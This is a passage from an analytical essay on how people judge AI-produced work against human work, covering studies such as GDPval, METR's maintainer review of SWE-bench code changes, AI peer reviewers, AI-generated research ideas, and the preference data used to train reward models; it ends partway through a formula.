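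*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports both ratings and results. Fifteen people played in teams against three kinds of AI opponent, with 90 rounds against each.

| Opponent | Rounds it won | Chosen as most humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Language model planning for trained players (LLM+RL) | 25.6% | 9 of 15 |
| Trained players without a planner (Flat RL) | 1.1% | 5 of 15 |
| BT | 13.3% | 1 of 15 |

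BT beat the human teams 12 times and Flat RL beat them once, but players rated BT lowest on every scale, including skill. BT's skill ratings matched how human it seemed better than how often it won. With 15 players, this is only weak evidence, and players who beat both opponents in most rounds may have judged skill by what they saw during play rather than by the final result. Players called an opponent humanlike when it adapted to them or picked up health packs when low on health, which are also reasonable signs of skill.

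People asked which written answer seems more human can still prefer the other one. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked the same 100 people both questions about pairs of answers, one written by AI and one taken from an online platform. They found the AI answers less humanlike in 93.3 percent of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4 percent. The researchers warn that asking both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies. The Minecraft judges could not easily have favoured the less humanlike player, because the experts they watched were so much better than the programs.

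Researchers can also measure humanlikeness without asking people for their impressions. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) compares records of people and AI agents operating a computer. The agents resembled people in their intermediate goals almost as much as people resembled one another, but the agents used the mouse and keyboard in different patterns and made fewer corrections. Someone watching the screen might notice these differences, which would not be visible in the finished document.

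## Professional work graded by people in the same occupation

A grader who sees only a finished document judges it by its contents and appearance, and may still recognise a model's habits in it. OpenAI used such graders in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a large test of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 mostly digital occupations, including accountants, nurses and film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks publicly, five per occupation, and based the main scores on those.

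The 220 tasks take a professional almost seven hours each on average. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to handling reservations. Graders from the same occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, and ranked the work by how well it fulfilled the request. Each comparison took over an hour on average, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers who compared news summaries typically took about four minutes. Each model did every task three times and three graders judged each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

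Two graders of the same work agreed 71 percent of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them declares a tie. Graders choosing at random would score 50 percent if they never declared ties, and 56 percent if they chose win, tie and loss equally often. The experts therefore seem to have shared a loose standard. If one piece of work in every pair really was better and all graders had the same chance of picking it, 71 percent agreement would put that chance at about 82 percent. A model whose work was better in 35 percent of comparisons would then appear to win 40 percent, because random errors pull a win rate towards 50 percent.

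In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of its comparisons. In a summary for a 2026 conference, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74 percent wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, 50 percent is too low a threshold for equality. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, a model equal to the professionals would score 55 percent. But the professionals won only about 26 percent of comparisons with the top model in the 2026 summary, so that model was ahead unless nearly half the comparisons were ties.

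A more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, nine more than the next model. The points are Elo ratings, which were first used in chess and are calculated from wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means the leader should beat the runner-up about 51 percent of the time. The lead doesn't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

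### What the blinding left in place

GDPval's graders were not told the source of the work they ranked, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that graders may have been able to infer it. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, so that graders would see the work as the model had produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, may therefore overstate the blinding when it describes the graders as ranking the work "without knowing which is which".

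Some of the clues were also real defects. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares where characters had failed to display, and a grader who had seen a few of these could probably recognise the next. Graders also had reason to look for AI work, since Patwardhan and colleagues state in a later version of the paper that all participants, including graders, knew the purpose of the project. The researchers do not report asking graders to guess the source, so there is no measure of how accurately they could identify AI work in this test.

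Graders who recognise the model's work could raise or lower its win rate. A lawyer who recognises the model's memo may mark it down out of resentment, or may trust its arithmetic without checking, as people sometimes trust an algorithm's estimates more than a person's. Recognising the work could also lead a grader to check for invented figures, which models sometimes produce, and finding them would justifiably lower the win rate. The size of the effect also depends on how many graders recognise the work. The 74 percent understates the quality of the work if graders were prejudiced against AI, and overstates it if they favoured AI.

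Differences between models don't show how much graders' recognition of AI work affected the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the professionals 12.5 percent of the time, and its GPT-5 did so 39 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that weaker models' work is easier to distinguish from human work, so GPT-4o may have scored lower partly because graders recognized its work more often, as well as because it did the tasks worse.

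Changes within one model are more informative, because its style presumably stays much the same. GPT-5's win rate rose by up to 6.1 points when it reasoned for longer. It fell when the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length by leaving out context, such as where to find particular data. Stylistic habits such as em dashes can hardly explain either change. The graders evidently responded to the work's content, whether or not they also reacted to its source.

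### Missed instructions and good layout

Graders had to justify their choices in writing. For the later version of the paper, the researchers identified the main kinds of failure in these explanations and had a model sort the explanations by kind. The table adds up the subtypes and shows each kind as a share of all the graded model's comparisons, including those it won.

| Model | Missed instructions | Formatting or file errors | Factual errors |
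|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4 | 22.6% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

Missed instructions include leaving out a requested file, section or chart, and delivering the wrong format. Gemini and Grok, for example, often didn't supply files promised in their responses. A second person could check these errors against the request, so they are task failures rather than matters of taste.

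But these categories cover only a minority of the losses. Claude lost 52.4 percent of its comparisons, and the labelled failures add up to at most 14.8 percent of comparisons, so in more than two thirds of its losses the grader gave no reason that fell into any of these categories. The professional's work may have been more thorough, but taste or suspicion could also have played a part. The sorting is not very stable, since GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting in the first version of the paper, while missed instructions are the more common failure in the later table.

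Appearance clearly affected the grades. According to the first version, Claude stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude won more often overall. Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text, which has little layout. The occupations also differ between file types, so layout may not be the whole explanation. But appearance is part of the task in much professional work. The golf club asked for a guide that was easy to follow and professionally branded, and a guide full of black squares would not meet either requirement. Rewarding good layout is also different from rewarding humanlikeness, since a model can produce tidier slides than most people do.

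Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-5's work with a longer prompt, in which they told the model to check its work for correctness, convert every page to an image and look for cut-off or overlapping text. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent. The black squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

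Better formatting can't account for all of those five points, because the researchers also prompted GPT-5 for correctness and completeness. They discouraged emojis, unusual characters and wordiness too, which may have made the work harder to recognise as AI-made. They also had GPT-5 produce four versions and another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. They could have isolated the effect of appearance by repairing only the layout of finished work and showing the original and repaired versions to different graders.

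### Graders who know the source, and experts who guess wrong

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay. Evaluators know which work is human because they judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. Knowing which work was human may have led evaluators to rate the AI's work higher or lower in both cases, but that can hardly explain the increase unless their attitude to AI changed a great deal in a year.

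In a smaller study, most experts misidentified the source of the work they rated. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experienced designers to rate three specifications for the API of a children's social media platform. An API is the set of requests through which one program can use another. Professional engineers had written two of the specifications, and a version of GPT-4o trained on Google's design rules had written the third. The experts saw no labels and rated each specification from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The AI's specification scored highest on ten qualities and tied with one of the human specifications on the other.

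After rating the three specifications, the experts had to say which one the AI had written. Only 3 of the 16 were right, and the other 13 chose one written by an engineer. Ahmad and colleagues call this significantly worse than chance, but 16 people guessing at random would do this badly or worse about one time in six. The result is better evidence that the experts couldn't recognise the AI's work than that something about it systematically misled them.

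Several experts who thought a human had written the AI's specification cited its consistency or its coverage of unusual cases. One thought it looked like the work of someone determined not to repeat old mistakes. The few who guessed correctly noticed much the same quality but found it "too elegant". Consistency made the specification seem human to some experts and machine-made to others, much as smooth movement did for people watching game characters.

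If the experts already had these beliefs while rating, any preference for human work would mostly have helped the AI. Ahmad and colleagues don't compare the ratings of experts who guessed correctly with those of experts who guessed wrongly, and with only three people in one group, the comparison would show little.

Polish may have hidden real flaws in the AI's specification. It gave parents no way to block types of content or restrict whom their children could follow, although the brief called for parental monitoring. Some experts also doubted that its way of handling likes and comments would work on a large platform. But the experts had not overlooked everything, as they gave it only 3.19 out of 5 for meeting the requirements. They gave the two human specifications 2.00 and 2.31.

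The ratings may also partly reflect adherence to Google's house style, since the AI had learned its rules and nine of the 16 experts knew them very well. With code, researchers can ask maintainers whether they would accept it, but nobody built a service from these specifications.

### Similar notes, but a preference for the AI's

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) removed one difference that the other designs left in place by telling participants that an AI had written both sets of work. Just over 100 disabled people, all with some training in diversity or disability issues, read a short story about a character with the same kind of disability as their own. They then saw two sets of notes on the story, one from GPT-4o and one based on what other disabled people had written. The notes marked phrases that treat disabled people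 as lesser, such as praise for managing an everyday task, then explained the problem and suggested a rewording.

Sentence by sentence, participants agreed with the human and AI notes equally often, 72.3 percent of the time on average. The human notes were slightly better at finding the phrases in six of the seven stories, and the AI notes were better at correcting them in six. But when participants chose between whole sets of notes, 43.9 percent preferred the AI's, 23.4 percent preferred the human ones and 32.7 percent preferred neither. The AI's win rate is 65 percent if ties are excluded and 60 percent if each tie counts as half a win.

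Both sets of notes had the same author label, so the label can't explain this preference. Participants might have guessed that a human wrote one set, but nothing prompted them to. Their comments suggest that they liked the AI's notes for being clear, concise and consistent. They valued the human notes for their empathy and grounding in experience, but found them wordy and complained that the corrections didn't always match the explanations. The last complaint is about more than style, because a correction fails if it leaves the stated problem in place. Such mismatches are also easier to see when reading a whole set of notes than when judging each part separately.

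The comparison put the human notes at a disadvantage, though. Smith and colleagues combined comments from several people, had GPT-4o draft a summary, and then edited it by hand to restore the original wording. When contributors disagreed, the notes had to include both views, which preserved their opinions but probably made the notes longer and less consistent. Contributors also had to keep each explanation under 300 characters and avoid personal examples, while GPT-4o had no such limits. Participants might have preferred notes written by one careful person.

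### Peer reviews graded point by point

A grader making an overall choice can weigh consistency, style and correctness however they like. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) limited this freedom by dividing reviews into separate criticisms. The team took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, together with the official reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms in their own fields.

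The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the evidence was sufficient. They also named the best and worst human reviewer for each paper. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

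| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct points were more important. A single overall score would have hidden this trade-off. Grading each point separately also keeps graders from accepting a false claim because it sounds confident. For example, Claude criticised an air pollution paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, and quoted the paper as support. A scientist who checked the manuscript found that the authors had corrected for the bias with their own equation. The criticism was therefore counted as an error, though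 it might have impressed someone skimming the whole review.

The grading wasn't blind even with this method, because the scientists' survey listed "AI Reviewer 1" to "AI Reviewer 3" separately from the human reviewers. The AI's criticisms also had a fixed format, with a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the human ones were ordinary paragraphs. A scientist who distrusted AI could have marked each of its points a little lower, although judging whether a specific claim is true must leave less room for that than giving a general impression.

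Having people in the same occupation grade the work also doesn't remove personal judgment. Two scientists grading the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86 percent of the time but on its significance only 60 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human depends heavily on significance, the criterion on which graders agreed least.

The instructions probably helped the AI too. They limited it to at most five important criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine and could include small corrections. This limit should make a high share easier to reach, because the reviewer can leave out its weaker points, though Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 gradings that met all three criteria, and GPT-5.2 received 259.

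That difference may help explain why GPT-5.2 did less well when the scientists judged whole reviews. They thought its review matched or exceeded the best human one for 48.6 percent of papers, even with ties counted in its favour. The AI notes on ableist language had the opposite result, as they were rated equal in the details but preferred as a whole. Prejudice against a labelled AI could have contributed to GPT-5.2's lower result. So could the comparison used, because GPT-5.2 was judged against whichever of up to three human reviewers the scientists had just picked as the best.

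Grading one criticism at a time also can't penalise a reviewer for what it failed to notice. To study this, Kim and colleagues used a model to find matching criticisms across the reviews. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46 percent of the specific criticisms that human reviewers had made. About 21 percent of the pairs of points from different AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with 3 percent for human reviewers. If all three AI reviewers raise the same sound objection, it counts as three successes, although the paper's authors need to hear it only once.

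## Code changes and research ideas: ratings checked against results

Scientists grading a peer review can check whether a criticism is correct by reading the manuscript, but they have nothing to check its importance against. For most work, including GDPval's office documents, the graders' verdict is the only measure of success. For code changes and research ideas, researchers can also measure success by running the code or carrying out the idea.

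### Code that passed its tests

An open-source software project usually has a few *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept into the shared code. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 bugs and other problems from such projects. AI companies have widely used it to measure how well their models write code. According to OpenAI, software grades each change by running two groups of tests. One group checks that the change solves the problem, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

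In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with maintainers' judgment. It paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

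The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human changes. METR treats this figure as a full score and divides the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34 percent of the time scores 50 percent. After this scaling, the models' scores from the maintainers averaged 24.2 points below their scores from the tests. Before the scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. The average rates follow from these two gaps. If a is the share of attempts that pass the tests and m is the share that maintainers accept, then

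a − m = 0.349

a − m/0.68 = 0.242

which gives the figures for AI in this table:

| | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, after scaling | 33% | 100% |

METR counts AI changes that failed the tests as rejected, so the maintainers accepted about 39 percent of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones. With the tests as the measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but with the maintainers' judgment as the measure, it reached that success rate only on problems that take a person about 8 minutes.

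The 68 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true rate could be from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the scaled gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect that person's strictness.

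METR warns against treating the result as a fair contest between people and AI. Human developers usually revise their changes after maintainers comment on them, while each model had a single attempt. Some of the difference between 39 and 68 percent may therefore come from comparing first drafts with finished versions.

### Did maintainers mark down machine-looking code?

METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. It notes in a footnote that they might still have worked it out. AI-written code often has typical mistakes and habits of style, and a maintainer might recognise a human change that was already part of the project. METR doesn't report asking the maintainers to guess, so we don't know how accurately they could tell. Recognising an accepted change should make a maintainer more likely to accept it again, which would widen the gap between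 human and AI acceptance rates. But the maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human changes, all of which their projects had already accepted.

The maintainers named the main reason for each rejection. There were three categories: the change did not fix the problem or had bugs of its own, it broke code elsewhere in the project, or its code quality was poor, meaning it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The first two are failures at the task that another programmer could confirm by running the code. The project's standards are also part of the task if the question is whether to accept a change, since later programmers will have to read and alter the code. But a complaint that code is too wordy is harder to disprove than a report of a bug, so a maintainer who simply disliked machine-written code could most easily express that dislike as a complaint about quality.

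This dislike could explain the whole difference only if maintainers had rejected about four in ten otherwise acceptable AI changes for looking machine-made. Their reasons for rejecting changes also varied between models in a way that general dislike would not predict. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more changes accepted than the model before it, but it also drew more complaints about changes that passed the tests but did not work.

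The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. They put about 85 percent of the human changes at least 80 percent of the way to acceptable. For AI changes that had passed the tests, the figure was about 59 percent, calculated the same way as before. The AI changes did clearly worse even on this looser standard, so pickiness about final details can't explain most of the gap.

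Some maintainers do reject code on sight in their everyday work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. In some cases their only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated, and in most they left no comment. METR's maintainers had less freedom to reject code this way, because they had to explain each verdict and could earn a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

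### Did the tests miss real faults?

The maintainers' complaints about broken code suggest that the tests missed some faults. This is plausible, because tests only check the cases that the people who wrote them thought of. But the maintainers could also be mistaken, since they had to judge the code mainly by reading it. METR had loaded old versions of the projects, on which the usual automatic checks no longer worked.

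In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the tests for SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer coding tasks, and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4 percent, and a separate one by software engineers put it at 34.1 percent. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the other review. If the tests METR used are similar, faults that the tests missed explain some of the maintainers' rejections, but probably not most of them.

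Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI found tests that required details missing from the instructions. Such tests would make METR's gap look too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 problems. They found a valid change for only one problem. If maintainers would accept failed changes at that rate, the scaled gap would shrink by about two points.

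OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. That could inflate test scores, but it doesn't easily explain the maintainers' verdicts, because a model that had memorised the human solution would presumably submit code the maintainers liked about as much as the original.

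The tests check what the code does, while the maintainers also judged whether they would want to look after it. A change that works but is badly organised should pass the tests and fail the review, so a rejection doesn't have to mean that the tests missed a fault or that the maintainers were prejudiced.

### Identical code with different author labels

Experiments with false labels give an idea of how much prejudice to expect against machine-written code. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) had 36 students judge real code changes in a brain scanner, with 25 seconds per change. People had written all the changes, but the labels randomly credited them to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted 78.0 percent of the changes credited to a machine, 79.7 percent of those credited to a man and 84.4 percent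 of those credited to a woman.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the students were biased against machines. But acceptance rates for changes labelled as a machine's and as a man's differ by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance with about 570 verdicts per label. The difference across all three labels is statistically significant mostly because the students accepted changes labelled as a woman's more often. Their comments show a clearer bias, describing the "machine" changes as worse 23 times and as better 8 times. The students seem to have believed that the "machine" changes were worse when they were not, but this belief had little effect on what they accepted.

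Crediting code to a machine can also raise one rating while lowering another. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students reviewed six code changes, each credited at random to a repair program or a human developer. They rated the style and readability of the "human" changes higher, but they rated the overall quality of the "machine" changes higher and were more willing to trust the machine with a critical task. They accepted both kinds about equally often. This suggests that people may expect a program to write ugly code that works, though a study of ten students is weak evidence.

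More recent experiments describe the code's author as a person who used AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9 percent lower but, according to Dataconomy (2025), did not reliably rate the code itself lower (the average quality ratings were 7.02 and 6.90). The engineers mainly thought less of the person, so an experiment that asked only about the author would have wrongly suggested a prejudice against AI code.

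*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) did not find even this penalty at Microsoft. In the experiment, 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The code was labeled as written with or without AI assistance, and its author was given either a junior or a very senior title. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The senior title raised ratings of the same code by 0.15 standard deviations and of its author's competence by 0.18. A label could therefore bias these engineers, and the experiment was large enough to detect it.

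Nearly all of these engineers (97.8 percent) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues think this is why the penalty disappeared. They note that in the experiment with 1,026 engineers, the penalty came almost entirely from those who had not adopted AI. But some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the sentence. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the sentence said AI had assisted, compared with 7 of 236 when it said AI had not.

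Suspicion might also affect a verdict indirectly, by changing how long a reviewer looks at the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they read human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-written. The participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer for the most complex part, but their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length. One participant explained that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did.

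If METR's maintainers did the same, they might have found real faults in AI changes while missing equally serious ones in human changes. Every rejection would be justified, but the comparison would be unfair. This remains a possibility, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether the extra time helped people find more faults.

In the experiments that recorded acceptance, the machine label lowered it by a few percentage points at most or had no reliable effect. Among changes that had passed the tests, METR's maintainers accepted AI ones at a rate 29 percentage points lower than human ones. Prejudice is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that gap, unless maintainers are much more hostile to AI than students were in 2020. They may be somewhat more hostile. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept human and AI changes without asking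 for an explanation, if both had passed the same automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 people were less willing to accept the AI change and 21 were more willing. But they were answering a general question with no code to read, and they may act differently when reviewing a particular change.

### Research ideas before anyone had tried them

Reviewers of a research idea have even less to go on, because there is nothing to run yet. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in language technology each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, for example to make them more accurate or less biased. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, then reviewed them without knowing which were written by people and which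 by the system.

A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style and format, a step called *style normalisation*, to better hide whether a human or an AI had written it. One of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, expert judges did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human and AI proposals apart, though a test this small could miss a modest ability to do so.

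Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. When a researcher picked the best AI ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. Both differences from the human average were statistically significant. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of theirs during the study, and on average the researchers ranked their submissions at about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted only its highest-ranked ones. The AI proposals were about 30 percent longer, and rewriting the style does not remove extra detail.

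The reviewers did not agree much with each other. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, and the other half agreed with them 56 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Reviews of finished papers at two AI conferences score 66 to 72 percent on the same measure. Reviewers evidently favored ideas that were exciting and novel, whether or not they thought them practical. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

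### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) was a follow-up in which 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from topics they had chosen, spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whose idea each was. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

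| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas went from leading on all four scores to trailing on all four. With only 43 ideas, none of the human leads is statistically reliable, so the new order is uncertain. Most of the leads become reliable if every review is counted separately, but the four or five reviews of each paper are not independent. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' did, a difference that is statistically reliable on all four scores.

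Luck probably explains part of the fall. Expected effectiveness averaged about 5.5 across all the AI ideas in the first study, but 6.0 among those that researchers later carried out. For the human ideas, the averages were 5.1 overall and 4.8 among those carried out. When reviewers disagree as much as these did, unusually high or low scores tend to move closer to the average the second time. The AI ideas fell 1.8 points further on effectiveness than the human ideas did. A full return to the earlier averages in both groups would account for only about 0.8 of those points.

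Changes made during the projects explain little. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned study of human participants with automatic scoring, which was cheaper. For one of these, an early reviewer had been excited by the planned analysis with native speakers of different languages, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. But leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas than on the human ones, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas.

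The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Before the experiments, many of them scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that success was hard to predict. Once they could see the results, they criticised one AI idea, for example, for doing little better than a basic prompt that asked the model to show empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

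Reviewers' beliefs about the source can hardly explain these changes. The proposals were all in one style, and researchers wrote all the later papers themselves, so the second set of reviewers saw no AI-written proposals. Hiding the source kept prejudice out of the first ratings, but it gave reviewers no information about whether a method would work. For most of the scores, an idea's rating before the experiments was only weakly related to its rating afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting after someone had tried them.

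The later scores, given to finished papers, are still ratings and can be wrong. But they are better informed, especially about effectiveness, which reviewers could judge from experimental results. The ideas all come from one old model and concern only prompting methods, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas current systems produce. It is better evidence about how experts judge proposals, which is less likely to have changed since 2024.

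Rating ideas one at a time also hides repetition. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI system generated for each topic were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares whole collections of ideas, to find out whether AI ideas are spread across the same kinds of research as the ideas in human-written papers.

Carrying out every idea is too expensive to be a routine check, so Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past experiments to predict which new ideas are likely to work. Training the model on reviewers' first impressions would be much cheaper, but it would learn to favour proposals that sound exciting. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still lists using experimental results to improve ideas as an open problem.

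## Preference data used to train chatbots

Chatbots learn partly from people's quick impressions. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, usually without trying out the advice. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices and gives every answer a score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In the usual version, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

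chance of preferring A = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent. The scores reflect any taste that raters share, even one they couldn't name. If raters slightly favoured answers with a friendly opening, the reward model would give friendly answers slightly higher scores, and the chatbot would learn to be friendly to everyone.

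Individual choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent if they had called it "slightly better". Averaging over thousands of choices removes most of this noise but preserves any taste the raters share.

Most preference data contain no human answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, two different models answered each question, and three to five people compared the answers. Raters can still reward humanlikeness in such pairs, but their choices don't show how they would have rated a person's answer.

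### WebGPT and the missing citations

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early exception, now mainly of historical interest. It trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The model first imitated about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same text-based browser. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. The best version of the model wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

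Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. A tie counts as half a win in both figures. The demonstrators had also quoted and cited web pages, so their answers looked much like the model's. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so for that comparison the researchers removed all citations and references from the model's answers, which would have revealed which ones were WebGPT's. They also hired new raters who didn't know the detailed criteria and gave them only brief instructions.

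Nakano and colleagues concede that this did not fully hide the source, because WebGPT's style still differed from that of Reddit users. Removing the references also gave raters less to go on when judging accuracy, since the references were meant to let them check facts without doing their own research. Having both sides work in the same format avoids this trade-off between hiding the source and informing raters, which is one reason the researchers consider the 56 percent result more meaningful than the 69 percent one. They don't report asking raters to guess the source in either comparison.

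The 13-point difference between the two results is weak evidence about the effect of blinding, because the opponents, raters and instructions also changed. Many questions on the forum had received only a few low-effort answers. WebGPT won these comparisons but was still not reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its answers were true 75 percent of the time but both true and informative only 54 percent of the time, which was below human performance.

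### A measure of humanlike tone

Even without human answers, preference data can show whether raters like an AI to sound human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured this with GPT-2, which can calculate how probable any piece of text is. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of an answer and compared the probabilities:

HumT(s) = log [(P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s)]

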